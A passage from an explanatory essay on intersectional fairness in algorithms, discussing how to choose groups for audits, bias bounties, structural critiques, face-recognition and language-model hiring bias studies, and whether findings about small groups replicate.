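Choosing the metric also means choosing which groups to protect. Nguyen and colleagues showed 234 people pairs of real defendants from Maryland with similar criminal histories, one labelled low-risk and the other high-risk. Some participants also saw the defendants' race, sex or age. Participants called the difference in labels fair in 54% of cases without the extra information, 56% with race, 54% with sex and 58% with age, and these figures did not differ by a statistically significant amount. They nevertheless recommend that the metric include age and sex but not race, based on participants' written explanations and American law. If a regulator followed this advice, a young man and an older woman with the same record could count as dissimilar, and the rule would allow a program to treat them differently.

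Judgments about groups can also enter through the choice of pairs. As Shah points out, if a program compares people only within their own community, it can give everyone in one community a score of 0 and everyone in another a score of 1 without breaking the rule. Comparing all pairs would prevent this, but *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) shows that nobody can guarantee fairness for every pair from a sample of judgments. Its method aims instead for fairness on average over large sets of pairs from a chosen class, so somebody still has to choose the class.

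Kong doubts that parity between individuals addresses racism or sexism, but Kong is discussing a rule that gives every applicant the same chance of a job. Individual fairness doesn't require that. If its similarity metric ignores race and sex, individual fairness forbids a company to prefer a white man to an equally qualified Asian woman, which directly protects against discrimination. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* argues that individual and group fairness express the same moral concerns.

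The reply is weaker when earlier discrimination has affected the qualifications themselves. In Kong's example, a metric based on past promotions would place Asian women far from white men, so the company could keep treating them differently. Dwork and colleagues suggest adjusting the metric so that the strongest members of a disadvantaged group count as similar to the strongest members of other groups. Some colleges do something similar when they add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students. But a regulator would first have to say which groups are disadvantaged, and Dwork and colleagues leave open how to adjust the metric for several groups that overlap, as women and Black people do.

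## Keeping the list of groups open, and studying structures instead

A regulator who adjusts a similarity metric to help disadvantaged groups has to list those groups first. Gasdaglis and Madva think no such list should ever be final, and that people who care about injustice should keep looking for whoever it leaves out. Kong thinks researchers should study how racism, sexism and other systems of oppression work, and that focusing on attributes distracts them from this. Neither view gives a single correct way to divide people into groups, so an auditor can't easily tell when an audit is finished.

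### Why a general theory regresses

Many writers on intersectionality hold that social categories "co-constitute" each other, so that what it means to be Black depends on gender, and what it means to be a woman depends on race. Gasdaglis and Madva accept that this is often true, but argue that treating it as a law about all categories leads to absurd results. If the oppression of Black people is not a real kind of thing because it differs between men and women, then the oppression of Black women is not one either, because it differs between rich and poor. The same argument applies to any group that can be divided further, so the theory ends up implying that there are no social groups. It also implies that Black people don't know what it is like to be Black, only what it is like to be Black, queer, able-bodied and so on.

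They imagine an employer that hires people over 40 and hires Muslims, but hires no Muslims over 40. Discrimination against this group is easy to picture. For example, the chief executive might have written a memo claiming that older Muslims, unlike younger Muslims or older Christians, would not fit in. But if every category always changes every other, we could conclude without any such evidence that every combination is a distinct target of discrimination, including pregnant Black Muslim women over 40 who were born in Canada.

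### Kant's two demands

Gasdaglis and Madva propose treating intersectionality as a regulative ideal, Immanuel Kant's term for an aim that guides inquiry without describing the world. Kant thought scientists should try to fit their knowledge into a single system, although they can never know that nature forms one.

This aim involves two opposing demands, to unify categories and to divide them. Under the principle of homogeneity, somebody who has classified cats and dogs separately should look for what they share, and may arrive at mammals. Under the principle of specification, somebody who has a category for canines should look for differences within it, and may find dogs, coyotes and wolves. Neither search has to succeed. In social research, somebody trying to unify categories might notice that workplace design excludes both pregnant and disabled people, and somebody trying to divide them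 might check whether a voting rule that doesn't mention race affects racial groups differently.

On this account, feminists and social scientists often generalized too eagerly, taking the experience of white middle-class women for that of all women. But dividing groups further is not enough to correct the mistake. Gasdaglis and Madva imagine a researcher who spends a career splitting whiteness into American, Australian and Scandinavian varieties and never asks whether it benefits men and women differently. They therefore add two requirements that Kant left out. Researchers should treat separate classifications, such as race and gender, "as if they are indefinitely mutually informing", and they should do so to reveal and resist injustice. The "as if" allows a researcher to look for an interaction without assuming that there is one.

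In Matsuda's method of "asking the other question," someone who finds one form of oppression then looks for another in the same place.

In Pedulla's salary experiment, dividing people into finer groups led to an explanation that covers all the groups, which is that stereotypes can offset each other. To explain why participants did not penalise the gay Black man, Pedulla had also asked them how threatening and how feminine each applicant seemed. Participants saw the gay Black man as less threatening because they saw him as more feminine, and these perceptions predicted the salaries they proposed.

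Terriquez studied a similar case in the movement of young undocumented immigrants in the United States. In the early 2010s, they borrowed the idea of coming out from gay activists and declared their legal status in public. They also asked whether their movement was neglecting its queer members, who could not work legally and might lose their homes if their families rejected them. The movement's organizations ran workshops and set up internships for these members, who went on to hold many leadership positions. Attention to this subgroup seems to have strengthened the movement, whereas Ehrenreich had feared that identity groups would keep splitting. This is a single case, and Terriquez warns that such benefits are not guaranteed.

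### Does the regress stop?

Gasdaglis and Madva argue that the regress is vicious only if one holds that categories always alter each other, without end. That theory implies endless division before anyone has collected data, so it must also provide a stopping point. A researcher who follows the regulative ideal doesn't need one, because she divides a group, looks at the results, and may find that dividing further changes nothing. In such cases, they write, "the social world may stop the regress on its own". They welcome the series of questions that remains, because good research should produce new questions.

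Keeping the list of groups open works well for a researcher, who can publish a result and carry on, but it is less useful to an auditor who has to tell a bank by a deadline whether it can use a program. If one division changes nothing, the next still might. For example, a program that accepts people with an even number of ten attributes looks fair until the tenth division. When groups are small, the auditor may also be unable to tell whether further divisions make no difference in society or there are too few records to show one.

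An auditor can still sign a limited statement that lists the groups examined, those for which the data were inconclusive, and the kind of evidence that would reopen the case. Medicines regulators similarly approve a drug and withdraw it if new side effects appear. The regulative ideal also helps to set priorities by directing attention to groups that may be suffering an injustice. But it gives no guidance on the tolerance, the budget or the deadline, which somebody else has to set.

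### Fractal concepts

Another philosophical answer to the regress draws on Hegel instead of Kant. It traces the trouble to the assumption that a concept such as "women" must be static and clearly defined. Whoever uses such a concept uncritically will exclude somebody. The proposed alternative is a fractal concept, one that is complex and keeps developing. (It has no connection with the fractal approach to variance described earlier.)

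Hegel's theory of the syllogism connects the universal, the particular and the individual, which here might be women, disabled women and one disabled woman. A fractal concept keeps these three levels in balance, so every woman contributes to what "women" means. If a woman doesn't fit the current understanding, that is a reason to revise that understanding rather than split off another group. The concept develops when people with different perspectives confront and recognise one another, and stops developing when privileged members try to dominate the others and claim the group's identity as their own.

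This addresses Young's worry that women would disappear as a group, since further differences enrich the concept instead of dissolving it. It also suggests that one person's testimony can be enough to change a category, as in Costanza-Chock's account of the airport scanner. It is less useful to an auditor, because a concept that is always developing never reaches a point where its groups are ready to count. Any table of rates therefore records only one stage of the concept.

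### Bias bounties

Computer scientists have a more practical way to keep a list open, which is to let anybody add to it. Software companies often pay outsiders to report security flaws. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) adapts this practice to unfairness. A participant, or "bias hunter", submits a group that a program serves badly, together with a model that serves that group better. Neither the group nor the model has to come from a set fixed in advance.

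The organisers accept a submission if

μ × Δ ≥ ε

where μ is the group's share of the population, Δ is the reduction in its error rate, and ε is the minimum gain. Suppose a lender's program is wrong about 20% of applicants. A hunter submits self-employed immigrants, who are 10% of applicants, and a model that cuts their error rate from 35% to 20%. The gain is 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015, which is enough if ε is 0.01. From then on the lender uses the new model for that group and the old program for everybody else, so the overall error rate falls by 1.5 points to 18.5%.

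Every accepted submission lowers the overall error rate by at least ε. If the rate starts at L, then after T updates it is at most L − Tε. It can't fall below zero, so

T ≤ L/ε ≤ 1/ε

The lender can therefore accept at most 20 updates, even if people keep submitting new groups. When the updates end, either the program predicts as well as the recorded information allows, or nobody has found a way to improve it by ε or more for any group. This is the closest an open process comes to final approval, and its value depends on who searched for improvements and how hard they tried.

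Under this standard, a program can be wrong about 5% of one group and 25% of another and still pass, if nobody can do better for the second group. Requiring a better model excludes groups that are hard for any program, such as photographs of partly covered faces. A submission also cannot succeed by grouping together everyone the program happened to misclassify, because the organisers test it on data they have held back, where such a group would show no real gain.

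Testing on a sample gives only an estimate of the gain, so Globus-Harris and colleagues accept submissions whose measured gain is at least three quarters of ε. With high probability, the real gain is then at least half of ε, and the maximum number of updates doubles to 2/ε. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of submissions but with the cube of 1/ε. For an ε of 0.01 and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 690 million records for a thousand submissions and 1.1 billion for a million. They mention a refinement that would cut these figures roughly tenfold. Most organisers would not need such strict worst-case guarantees, but the researchers' own test sets had at most about 39,000 records, so their experiments have no guarantee at that level of precision.

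### Size and order still matter

The minimum gain weights groups by size, as Kearns and colleagues' rule does, so a submission for a group that makes up less than ε of the population can never qualify. Globus-Harris and colleagues say some allowance of this kind is unavoidable with limited data, but Himmelreich and colleagues' objection to size weighting applies here too.

The rewards add to the problem. If organisers pay in proportion to μ × Δ, they know the maximum cost in advance, because the total gain can't exceed the initial error rate. A lender that paid $1,000 for each percentage point cut from its 20% error rate would never pay more than $20,000. But a hunter would earn $1,500 for a 3-point improvement for half the population and only $1,200 for a 30-point improvement for a group of 4%. This gives hunters who want money a reason to look for large groups first.

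Groups overlap, so an update for one can harm another. After each update, the organisers check whether any earlier version of the program did noticeably better for a group already on the list. If so, they go back to using that version for the group. These repairs count towards the limit of 2/ε, so they must also end.

The repairs protect only groups that somebody has already submitted. Globus-Harris and colleagues tested the method on US census data, starting with a deliberately crude program and updating it for as many as eleven groups defined by race, sex or age. When the program predicted income in Oregon, its error rate for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders rose markedly after updates for young and middle-aged people, before it had been updated for them. The test data included only about 110 Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

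The order of submissions also made a difference, so an open list can favour some groups because of when they were added. The researchers introduced the same groups in two different orders for a program that predicts employment in New York. The overall error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other, and they describe the differences between groups as generally small. But the error rate for Black people differed by 6.5 percentage points between the two orders.

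There have been few trials with human participants. Globus-Harris and colleagues ran an informal one in spring 2022 with 83 students in 36 teams at the University of Pennsylvania. To save time, they left out the technique that lets many submissions safely share one test set, so the trial could not test that part of the theory. *Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a further experiment with this approach. Participants specialise in particular groups, whereas teams in ordinary machine-learning competitions all try to improve the same overall score. It suggests that a beginner who understands a specific fairness problem could contribute. But someone in Costanza-Chock's position could describe what the scanner does wrong and still have no better model to submit.

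Twitter took a looser approach in 2021, when it ran a week-long bounty on the program that cropped its users' images. Participants sent written reports to human judges. This let them describe harms that no error rate captures, but the event took a lot of labour. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) reports a concern that companies running their own bounties have a potential conflict of interest and little incentive to act on what they learn. The proposed remedy is for affected communities to own the bounties.

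Both formats need somebody to notice the problem, and the algorithmic one also needs it to appear in the data. Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't help people who are missing from the sample or whose relevant features nobody recorded. If a group's error rate stays high despite many hunters, they take this as a sign that developers should collect better data.

### From attributes to oppression

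More accurate predictions are not always fairer. In the hiring example, a bounty would reward someone for predicting more accurately that the company will not promote Asian women. Kong would say that such a program reproduces the company's racism and sexism more precisely.

Kong argues that Black women are oppressed because racism and sexism shape how others treat them, not because of the two attributes themselves. She applies this to face recognition programs that make the most mistakes on Black women. An engineer might trace the mistakes to training data with few pictures of Black women and add more. Kong asks why there were so few. The crowdworkers who collect images may think of white men as typical humans. They are also badly paid and can lose their work if they question instructions. The engineers, most of them white men, may not notice the gap, and technology companies rarely create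 jobs for people who have studied the history of racism. Adding pictures would fix the programs without changing these conditions.

Kong also denies that equal rates are always fair. Suppose a philosophy department uses a computer program to choose among 30 white men and 3 Black women. At a 33% admission rate, statistical parity would mean admitting ten men and one woman. But Black people earn about 1% of American philosophy doctorates and nearly 9% of doctorates in all subjects, a gap Kong attributes to a shortage of mentors and an unwelcoming culture. She thinks the program may need to admit two or all three of the Black women to counteract this. An American university could hardly adopt that remedy now, because the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023, a year after Kong's article appeared.

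Some harms don't involve distributing anything. Kong cites Safiya Noble's finding that a Google search for "unprofessional hairstyles for work" returned pictures of Black women, while a search for professional ones returned pictures of white women. The harm lies in the message, so there is no acceptance rate to equalise, and correcting the results later does little for the dignity of the people they demeaned.

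Kong therefore distinguishes weak fairness from strong fairness. Weak fairness means removing bias from a program after somebody finds it, for example by equalising rates across intersectional groups. Strong fairness means using programs to challenge oppression and make society fairer. She proposes that developers ask how racism and sexism enter a program, how the program sustains them, and how to redesign the whole development process to resist them.

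This could change how auditors judge courtroom risk scores. Kong asks whether the scores are meant to keep people in prison longer or to help them avoid the poverty, violence and addiction that lead back to crime. If a high score led to housing or treatment instead of a longer sentence, a false positive would give someone unneeded help rather than extra prison time. The same gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants would then have a very different moral meaning, which an auditor could not learn from the rates alone.

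Some researchers may object that this is beyond the scope of computer science. Kong agrees that they can't end oppression alone, but replies that their programs affect who goes to prison and who gets a job or a loan. She wants them to work with prisoners, defendants, judges, social workers and scholars in other fields before releasing a program.

The admissions example also raises a difficulty for Kong, who gives no rule for how far to divide applicants before adjusting their chances, or for how large the adjustment should be. To give Black women a better chance, the department has to decide that they are the group to favour. But disabled Black women and Black women from poor families may face further barriers, and so may groups not in the example.

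### What fairness researchers leave out

Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, tested Kong's complaint against the literature. They searched for papers on intersectionality and machine learning, selected 30, and checked each for six themes that the sociologists Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge consider central to intersectionality. For each theme they wrote three or four questions, such as whether a paper mentions power, and counted the paper as covering the theme if the answer to at least one was yes.

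| Theme | Papers covering it |
|---|---|
| Complexity, such as many overlapping groups | 97% |
| Social inequality | 83% |
| Social justice | 83% |
| Relations between social structures and categories | 60% |
| Social context | 57% |
| Power | 53% |

These figures are generous, because a paper needed to answer just one question on a topic to count as covering it. Only 7% of papers answered three or more questions about relations. None of the 11 engineering papers covered power, context, relations or inequality. Among papers that cited scholarship on intersectionality, 64% covered power, compared with 25% of the others, which is two of only eight papers.

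Ovalle and colleagues found that many papers treat intersectionality as another name for fairness between combined groups, including one that joined ethnicity and marital status into a single variable. They also object to some papers describing programs as exercising power, since this hides the people who choose what a program is for. They criticise Foulds and colleagues for filling gaps in data on Black women with patterns from white women and Black men without discussing the social assumptions behind this.

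The review records what researchers wrote, so it doesn't show that the 30 papers produced worse programs. A paper could discuss power at length and still propose a useless method. For 19 of the papers, the review relies on only one reader's judgment. Ovalle and colleagues say they do not reject fairness between subgroups outright. They want researchers to explain where the groups come from, state how their own choices might sustain inequality, and learn from the communities that programs harm.

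### Advice for developers

Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame*, tried to turn such criticism into instructions. They found 268 papers at two conferences that mentioned intersectionality, kept the 63 that took the broader view of it, and extracted 206 recommendations. They grouped these into five steps:

1. Insist on a team from several disciplines before discussing technical details.
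2. Write down the team's own position in society and whose perspectives it lacks.
3. Invite the people whom the program might harm, pay them, and offer them shared control.
4. Work out who benefits from the program, who bears the risk and who has power over it.
5. Only then decide what data and fairness measures can contribute.

The last step includes what they call the "zero question" of whether AI suits the problem at all. Their opening example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used an algorithmic system and wrongly pursued 26,000 families for fraud. People with dual nationality suffered disproportionately. A standard fairness audit might have led officials to spread false accusations more evenly, while asking the zero question could have made them consider whether they should be hunting for fraud in this way.

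Vethman and colleagues also describe a project that comes close to Kong's strong fairness. Suresh and colleagues worked with activists who monitor killings of women, for which official data are often incomplete. Together they built datasets and programs that help the activists find and record cases. The project didn't have to equalise anything between groups, because its purpose was to fight an injustice.

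Twenty-seven people at a Dutch research institute discussed drafts of the recommendations in a workshop. Participants valued the drafts as a way to explain intersectionality to colleagues, but some feared that they didn't know enough, or doubted that their employers would let them question a project's goals. The workshop tested whether the advice seemed practical, but not whether developers who follow it build fairer programs.

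Choosing whom to invite raises the original problem again. Vethman and colleagues advise teams that include women or queer people to ask whether these members come only from "the most privileged subgroup". A team could ask the same question about each new person it invites, so it needs a reason to stop inviting people, just as an auditor needs a reason to stop dividing groups.

### Do systems of oppression multiply too?

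Kong suggests that computer scientists face the regress because they define fairness only in terms of attributes. But the passage she quotes from Gasdaglis and Madva to explain the regress is about kinds of oppression. If racism works differently when combined with sexism, it may also work differently when class oppression is added. Kong mentions racism, sexism, classism, ableism, heterosexism and the assumption that everybody is either male or female. These six systems have 57 combinations of two or more, and there is no obvious reason for the list to end at six.

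Studying systems instead of attributes therefore doesn't stop the regress. In both cases, Gasdaglis and Madva would look for each further interaction rather than assume it must exist.

The structural view does have an advantage once an investigation has found a cause. In Crenshaw's example, shelters turned away women who spoke no English. An auditor who counts groups could divide these women by age, disability and nationality without end. An investigator who finds the language rule doesn't need a complete list of groups to know that it is harmful. The investigator can ask the shelters to drop the rule and hire interpreters, which helps all of these women whatever their other attributes.

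But somebody had to suspect the rule before investigating it, and a low admission rate for immigrant women could raise that suspicion. The shelter would also need to check whether more of these women got help after the change. If undocumented women still stayed away because they feared deportation, the rate for all women who speak no English might rise while theirs did not.

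## Do finer audits find real harm or noise?

A low rate for a small group is a useful clue only if it reflects more than chance, and people who favor different stopping rules disagree about how often it does. Those who would protect every group an algorithm can find expect finer groups to reveal real mistreatment, while those who would stop dividing when groups have too little data expect many false alarms. The size of a disparity can't resolve this disagreement, because small groups show large disparities even when a program treats everybody identically. Checking whether a disparity appears again with new people or new programs is more informative.

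### Face analysis

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. They collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist classified each person's skin type. They built the collection to represent the four groups they compared. The last column below adds the separate effects of sex and skin type to the rate for lighter-skinned men.

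| Error rate | Lighter men (385) | Lighter women (296) | Darker men (318) | Darker women (271) | Sum predicts for darker women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 7.7% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 5.9% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 18.8% |

All three programs did much worse on darker-skinned women than the sum predicts. Face++ classified darker-skinned men more accurately than any other group, but an auditor who checked skin type alone would have found error rates of 16.5% for darker faces and 4.7% for lighter ones, and might have concluded that the program was inaccurate on dark skin in general.

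Chance does not plausibly explain the gap. For Microsoft, which had the smallest gap, the 95% interval for darker-skinned women runs from about 16% to 26%, while the interval for darker-skinned men ends below 9%. Photograph quality was a more serious worry, because most of the darker faces came from African parliaments, whose pictures tended to have lower resolution. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore separately analyzed the 437 South Africans, whose photographs were good and consistent. The error rates for darker-skinned women were 24%, 36% and 33%, and no other group's rate exceeded 6%. This check included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, but zero errors among 27 people would still make a true rate above about 11% unlikely. The cause is less certain, but the researchers suggest that skin type may go together with face shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training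 data.

Researchers repeated the test on the same faces in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The gap between the best and worst group had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. The companies had no access to the photographs, so the improvement can't have come from training on them. Two companies outside the first audit, Amazon and Kairos, had error rates of 31% and 23% for darker-skinned women. The disparity had now appeared in five companies' products, though all five were tested on the same 1,270 people.

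### Later tests of face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran much larger tests of a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In one part, NIST used 8.2 million police photographs and made about three million comparisons between different people for each of six combinations of race and sex. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* quotes one example in which the false match rate was 0.025% for Black men and 0.1% for Black women, or 2.5 and 10 times the rate for white men. At those rates, three million comparisons would produce about 300 false matches for white men, 750 for Black men and 3,000 for Black women. The same people appear in many comparisons, so the evidence is weaker than three million independent tests would give, but differences this large are still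 unlikely to be noise.

British police use face recognition to compare pictures of suspects with more than 19 million custody photographs. A false positive gives the police an innocent person's photograph as a possible match. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the program at a low threshold, it found false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The 5.5% was an average of about 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had argued for this system because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

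Disparities of this kind can shrink as programs improve. The British government has bought a replacement that it says has no statistically significant bias, though how reassuring that is depends on how many people from each group the test included. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* describes smaller demographic gaps among the newest programs that estimate age from a face. An audit result therefore applies to one version of a program, and failing to reproduce it on a later version does not show that the original finding was noise.

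### Searching through many groups

The face studies compared a few groups chosen in advance. Kearns and colleagues instead searched for the worst-treated group among all those that can be defined by a cutoff on a weighted sum of attributes. In their first experiment, a program predicted which of 1,994 American communities were in the top 30% for violent crime. The 18 protected attributes included the racial make-up of residents and police, average incomes by race, and the share of residents who spoke little English.

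Without any fairness requirement, the program was wrong about 12% of communities, compared with 30% for always predicting low crime. Removing all the unfairness the search could find raised the error to 21%, with many compromises in between. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) describes one that raised the error from 12% to 16% and reduced the largest size-weighted disparity in false positive rates from 0.026 to below 0.005. This means the largest surplus or shortfall of false alarms in any group fell from about 52 communities to fewer than 10.

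Some of those 52 could be due to chance. Suppose the program wrongly flagged 10% of the roughly 1,400 lower-crime communities at random. A regression on 18 attributes would typically find a group with about 19 false alarms too many or too few, a weighted disparity of about 0.01. The original 0.026 is well above this, so the program probably did treat some kinds of community differently. The corrected 0.005 is below it, which suggests the training partly fitted chance patterns in these 1,994 records. Kearns and colleagues measured everything on the data they had used for training, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement would carry over to other communities.

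They also ran a check that is easier to interpret, testing 400 groups one by one, each defined only by the percentages of white and Black residents. Before any correction, 61% of these groups had a weighted disparity above 0.02, and the largest was 0.028. With two attributes, the same calculation gives a chance level of only about 0.003. The pattern was also systematic, since the program raised more false alarms about communities with many white and few Black residents. After 1,301 rounds of training, the largest disparity fell below 0.0028.

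In the second paper, the researchers also tested whether fairness on single attributes would have been enough. They trained programs to equalise false positive rates for each protected attribute separately, then searched for unfairness to combined groups.

| Data | Records | Protected attributes | Did fairness on single attributes protect combined groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and crime | 1,994 | 18 | Only partly |
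| Law school | 2,053 | 4 | Almost completely |
| Census income | 2,021 | 3 | Only partly |
| Student performance | 396 | 5 | Not reliably |

The law school and census results differ even though the two datasets have similar sizes and numbers of attributes, so an auditor could not have predicted from those features which program would need a finer check. The student result is much weaker evidence. The new method reduced the weighted disparity to zero and the ordinary method reduced it to 0.002 at best, a difference of less than one student among 396.

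### Language models that assess job applicants

Auditors of language models can avoid the shortage of data by writing as many applications as they need and changing only the applicant's apparent identity. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than similarly qualified men, but gave Black men lower scores than similarly qualified white men. These differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. A comparison by race alone would have understated the penalty for Black men by averaging their scores with those of Black women.

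Wilson and Caliskan had found a different pattern in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). They tested three models that rank résumés by how well they match a job description. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests and names associated with women in only 11%. Black men again did badly, but these models mostly preferred men to women.

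Karvonen and Marks then made the task more realistic in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) by adding details such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. Interview rates now differed by up to 12%, and wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Both 2025 studies tested GPT-4o, so the choice of models alone can't explain why the racial bias changed direction.

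With samples this large, sampling noise explains little of the disagreement. The results are real for the prompts and models each team tested, but they do not transfer reliably to other settings. An employer would therefore have to audit the model with its own instructions and job descriptions, and repeat the audit after changing either. Developers have since replaced the models in these studies, so the figures may also be out of date.

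### When finer corrections change little

Even when a disparity between groups is real, a finer correction may improve little. Hansen, Devic and colleagues tested this for multicalibration in *When Is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024). They trained models ranging from simple decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters on tables, images and text, then applied methods that correct scores within many overlapping groups.

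Programs whose scores were already accurate on average tended to be fairly accurate within groups too, so the group correction added little. This makes sense because each correction reduces squared error, and a program that has already minimised its error well should need few large corrections. The correction helped more with badly calibrated programs and with large image and language models. Ordinary calibration, which ignores groups, sometimes achieved much of the same improvement.

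Hansen and colleagues' finding is evidence against routinely applying a complicated correction, but not against checking groups. A group's scores can be inaccurate even when the average is accurate, and the auditor has to look at the group to find out. The finding also concerns only calibration. A program can be well calibrated for Black women and still accept them much less often than others, so the finding does not conflict with the face or hiring studies.

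Finer audits also find more in some datasets than in others. The tests in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, described earlier, certified an average of 61 disparities in the census data and 27 in COMPAS, but almost none in the German credit data. If the tests wrongly certify about 7% of fairly treated groups, as they did in a simulation, about 15 of the 61 and 2 or 3 of the 27 would be due to chance. Most of these findings therefore look real, though the groups overlap and several findings may have the same cause.

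### Verdicts that change with the sample

Auditors usually train a program on part of a dataset and test it on the rest. Randomly dividing the same records a different way produces a slightly different program and a different test, which sometimes reverses the verdict on fairness. According to *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, Barrainkua and colleagues showed that conclusions about fairness are unstable under resampling, and Rosenblatt and Witter showed that accounting for uncertainty can reverse the ranking of programs by fairness.

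Chance could reverse a ranking. Suppose two programs both have an overall acceptance rate of 50%, and each is tested on a different sample of 100 disabled women. The first accepts 40 and the second accepts 46. The second looks fairer, but the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. If both programs really accepted 43% of disabled women, chance alone would produce a gap of 6 points or more in roughly two out of five such comparisons, so a buyer who chose the second program for its fairness might be relying on noise.

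*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* examined groups defined by up to three attributes over 20 random divisions of the data. A fixed tolerance gave inconsistent verdicts across these divisions, and even the significance test did so for one group in the census data. No single cutoff on size-weighted disparity separated the groups that failed the significance test from those that passed. Ferrara concludes from these experiments that what standard measures flag in small groups is often noise.

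These repetitions are a limited test because all 20 divisions draw on the same records. If the original dataset happens to contain unusually unlucky members of a group, the disparity will recur in most divisions. Repetition can therefore expose a verdict as unreliable if it changes between divisions, but confirming a stable verdict requires data on people outside the dataset.

### How deep can an audit go?

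Whether a finding replicates depends on the number of people in each group and the size of the gap, so there is no particular number of attributes at which findings stop replicating. Suppose a program's overall error rate is 20%, all groups are equally large, and an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap in any given group. The total number of people needed is roughly as follows.

| Yes-or-no attributes | Groups | To detect a 5-point gap | To detect a 20-point gap |
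|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2,000 | 125 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,000 | 250 |
| 5 | 32 | 16,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 514,000 | 32,000 |

These figures are not corrected for testing many groups, and a Bonferroni correction for 1,024 tests would roughly triple the last row. Real groups also vary widely in size, so an audit would need a much larger total sample to include enough people from the smallest ones. Still, a disparity as large as the one in *Gender Shades* could be detectable with five or more attributes, while a gap of a few points may be undetectable with three.

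The best-replicated findings here involve two attributes, though there is some evidence for three. The vendor Verihubs quotes a NIST report in which a program was set to produce one false match in 25,000 comparisons for Polish men aged 35 to 50. At the same setting, the rate for Nigerian women aged 65 and over was about one in 35, some 700 times higher. The two groups differ in sex, age and region of birth, so the comparison doesn't show how much the third attribute added. NIST left age out of the comparison groups for its police photographs because the data contained too few older people.

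Some studies use more attributes, but they mostly address questions other than whether finer audits find real harm or noise. The communities experiment used 18 attributes but did not test the results on new data. The study of access to primary care, described earlier, used five to divide up the variation across a population, which does not show how any particular small group fares.

Auditors can also divide a single attribute more finely. Buolamwini and Gebru merged six skin types into two, partly to reduce the effect of labelling mistakes. *Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) added a second dimension, hue from red to yellow, and found biases in datasets and programs that a scale from light to dark had missed. But *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used a program to sort the faces in several widely used datasets into ten skin tones, and found that no dataset had a significant number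 of people with the five darkest. An auditor using these datasets may therefore have too few faces to test those groups.

### What would settle the question

A good test would separate finding groups from confirming them. Suppose an auditor randomly splits records of two million decisions into halves. In the first half, the auditor tests 1,000 groups at the 5% level and finds 60 apparent disparities, only slightly more than the 50 expected by chance. The auditor notes the direction of each gap, then tests only those 60 groups in the second half. If all 60 disparities were noise, one or two would recur in the same direction. If 40 recurred, most of the original findings would be real.

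Doing this separately for groups defined by two, three, four and five attributes would show how the share of confirmed findings changes as attributes are added. But findings about smaller groups fail to replicate more often even when the disparity is real, so the auditor would need a comparison. If groups defined by four attributes typically have 50 members, the auditor could draw random samples of 50 from a large group with a known disparity of similar size and see how often the test detects it. If the four-attribute findings recur about as often, their failures are probably due to small samples, but a much lower rate would mean that many were false alarms.

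The halves share the same program and population, so the auditor would then have to repeat the test with people from another place or period. The auditor should also list separately the groups that researchers had named in advance because of testimony or a suspicious rule. Comparing the confirmation rate of these groups with that of groups found by a search would show whether knowledge of discrimination helps auditors find real disparities.

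Publishing every result, including the failures, would matter as much as the design. Otherwise, striking findings would reach the public more often than dull ones, and organisations could withhold embarrassing ones. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner of the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, complained that the office had learned of the bias found in the British police tests only the week before, despite regular contact with the government and the police.

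## One hiring audit under each stopping rule

Suppose a company uses a program to choose which of 10,000 applicants to interview. An auditor sorts the applicants by sex and by twenty ethnic backgrounds, which makes 40 groups. The program selects 30% of all applicants and 35% of the group with the highest selection rate. The group with the lowest rate consists of 60 women of one background, of whom the program selects 9, or 15%. At the overall rate, it would have selected 18 of them.

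### The verdicts on 60 women

The women make up 0.6% of the applicants, and their rate is 15 percentage points below average, so their size-weighted disparity is 0.006 × 0.15 = 0.0009. The program passes with a tolerance of 0.005. It would pass even if it had selected none of them, because the gap would then be 30 points and the disparity 0.006 × 0.30 = 0.0018. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows an auditor to ignore a sufficiently small group.

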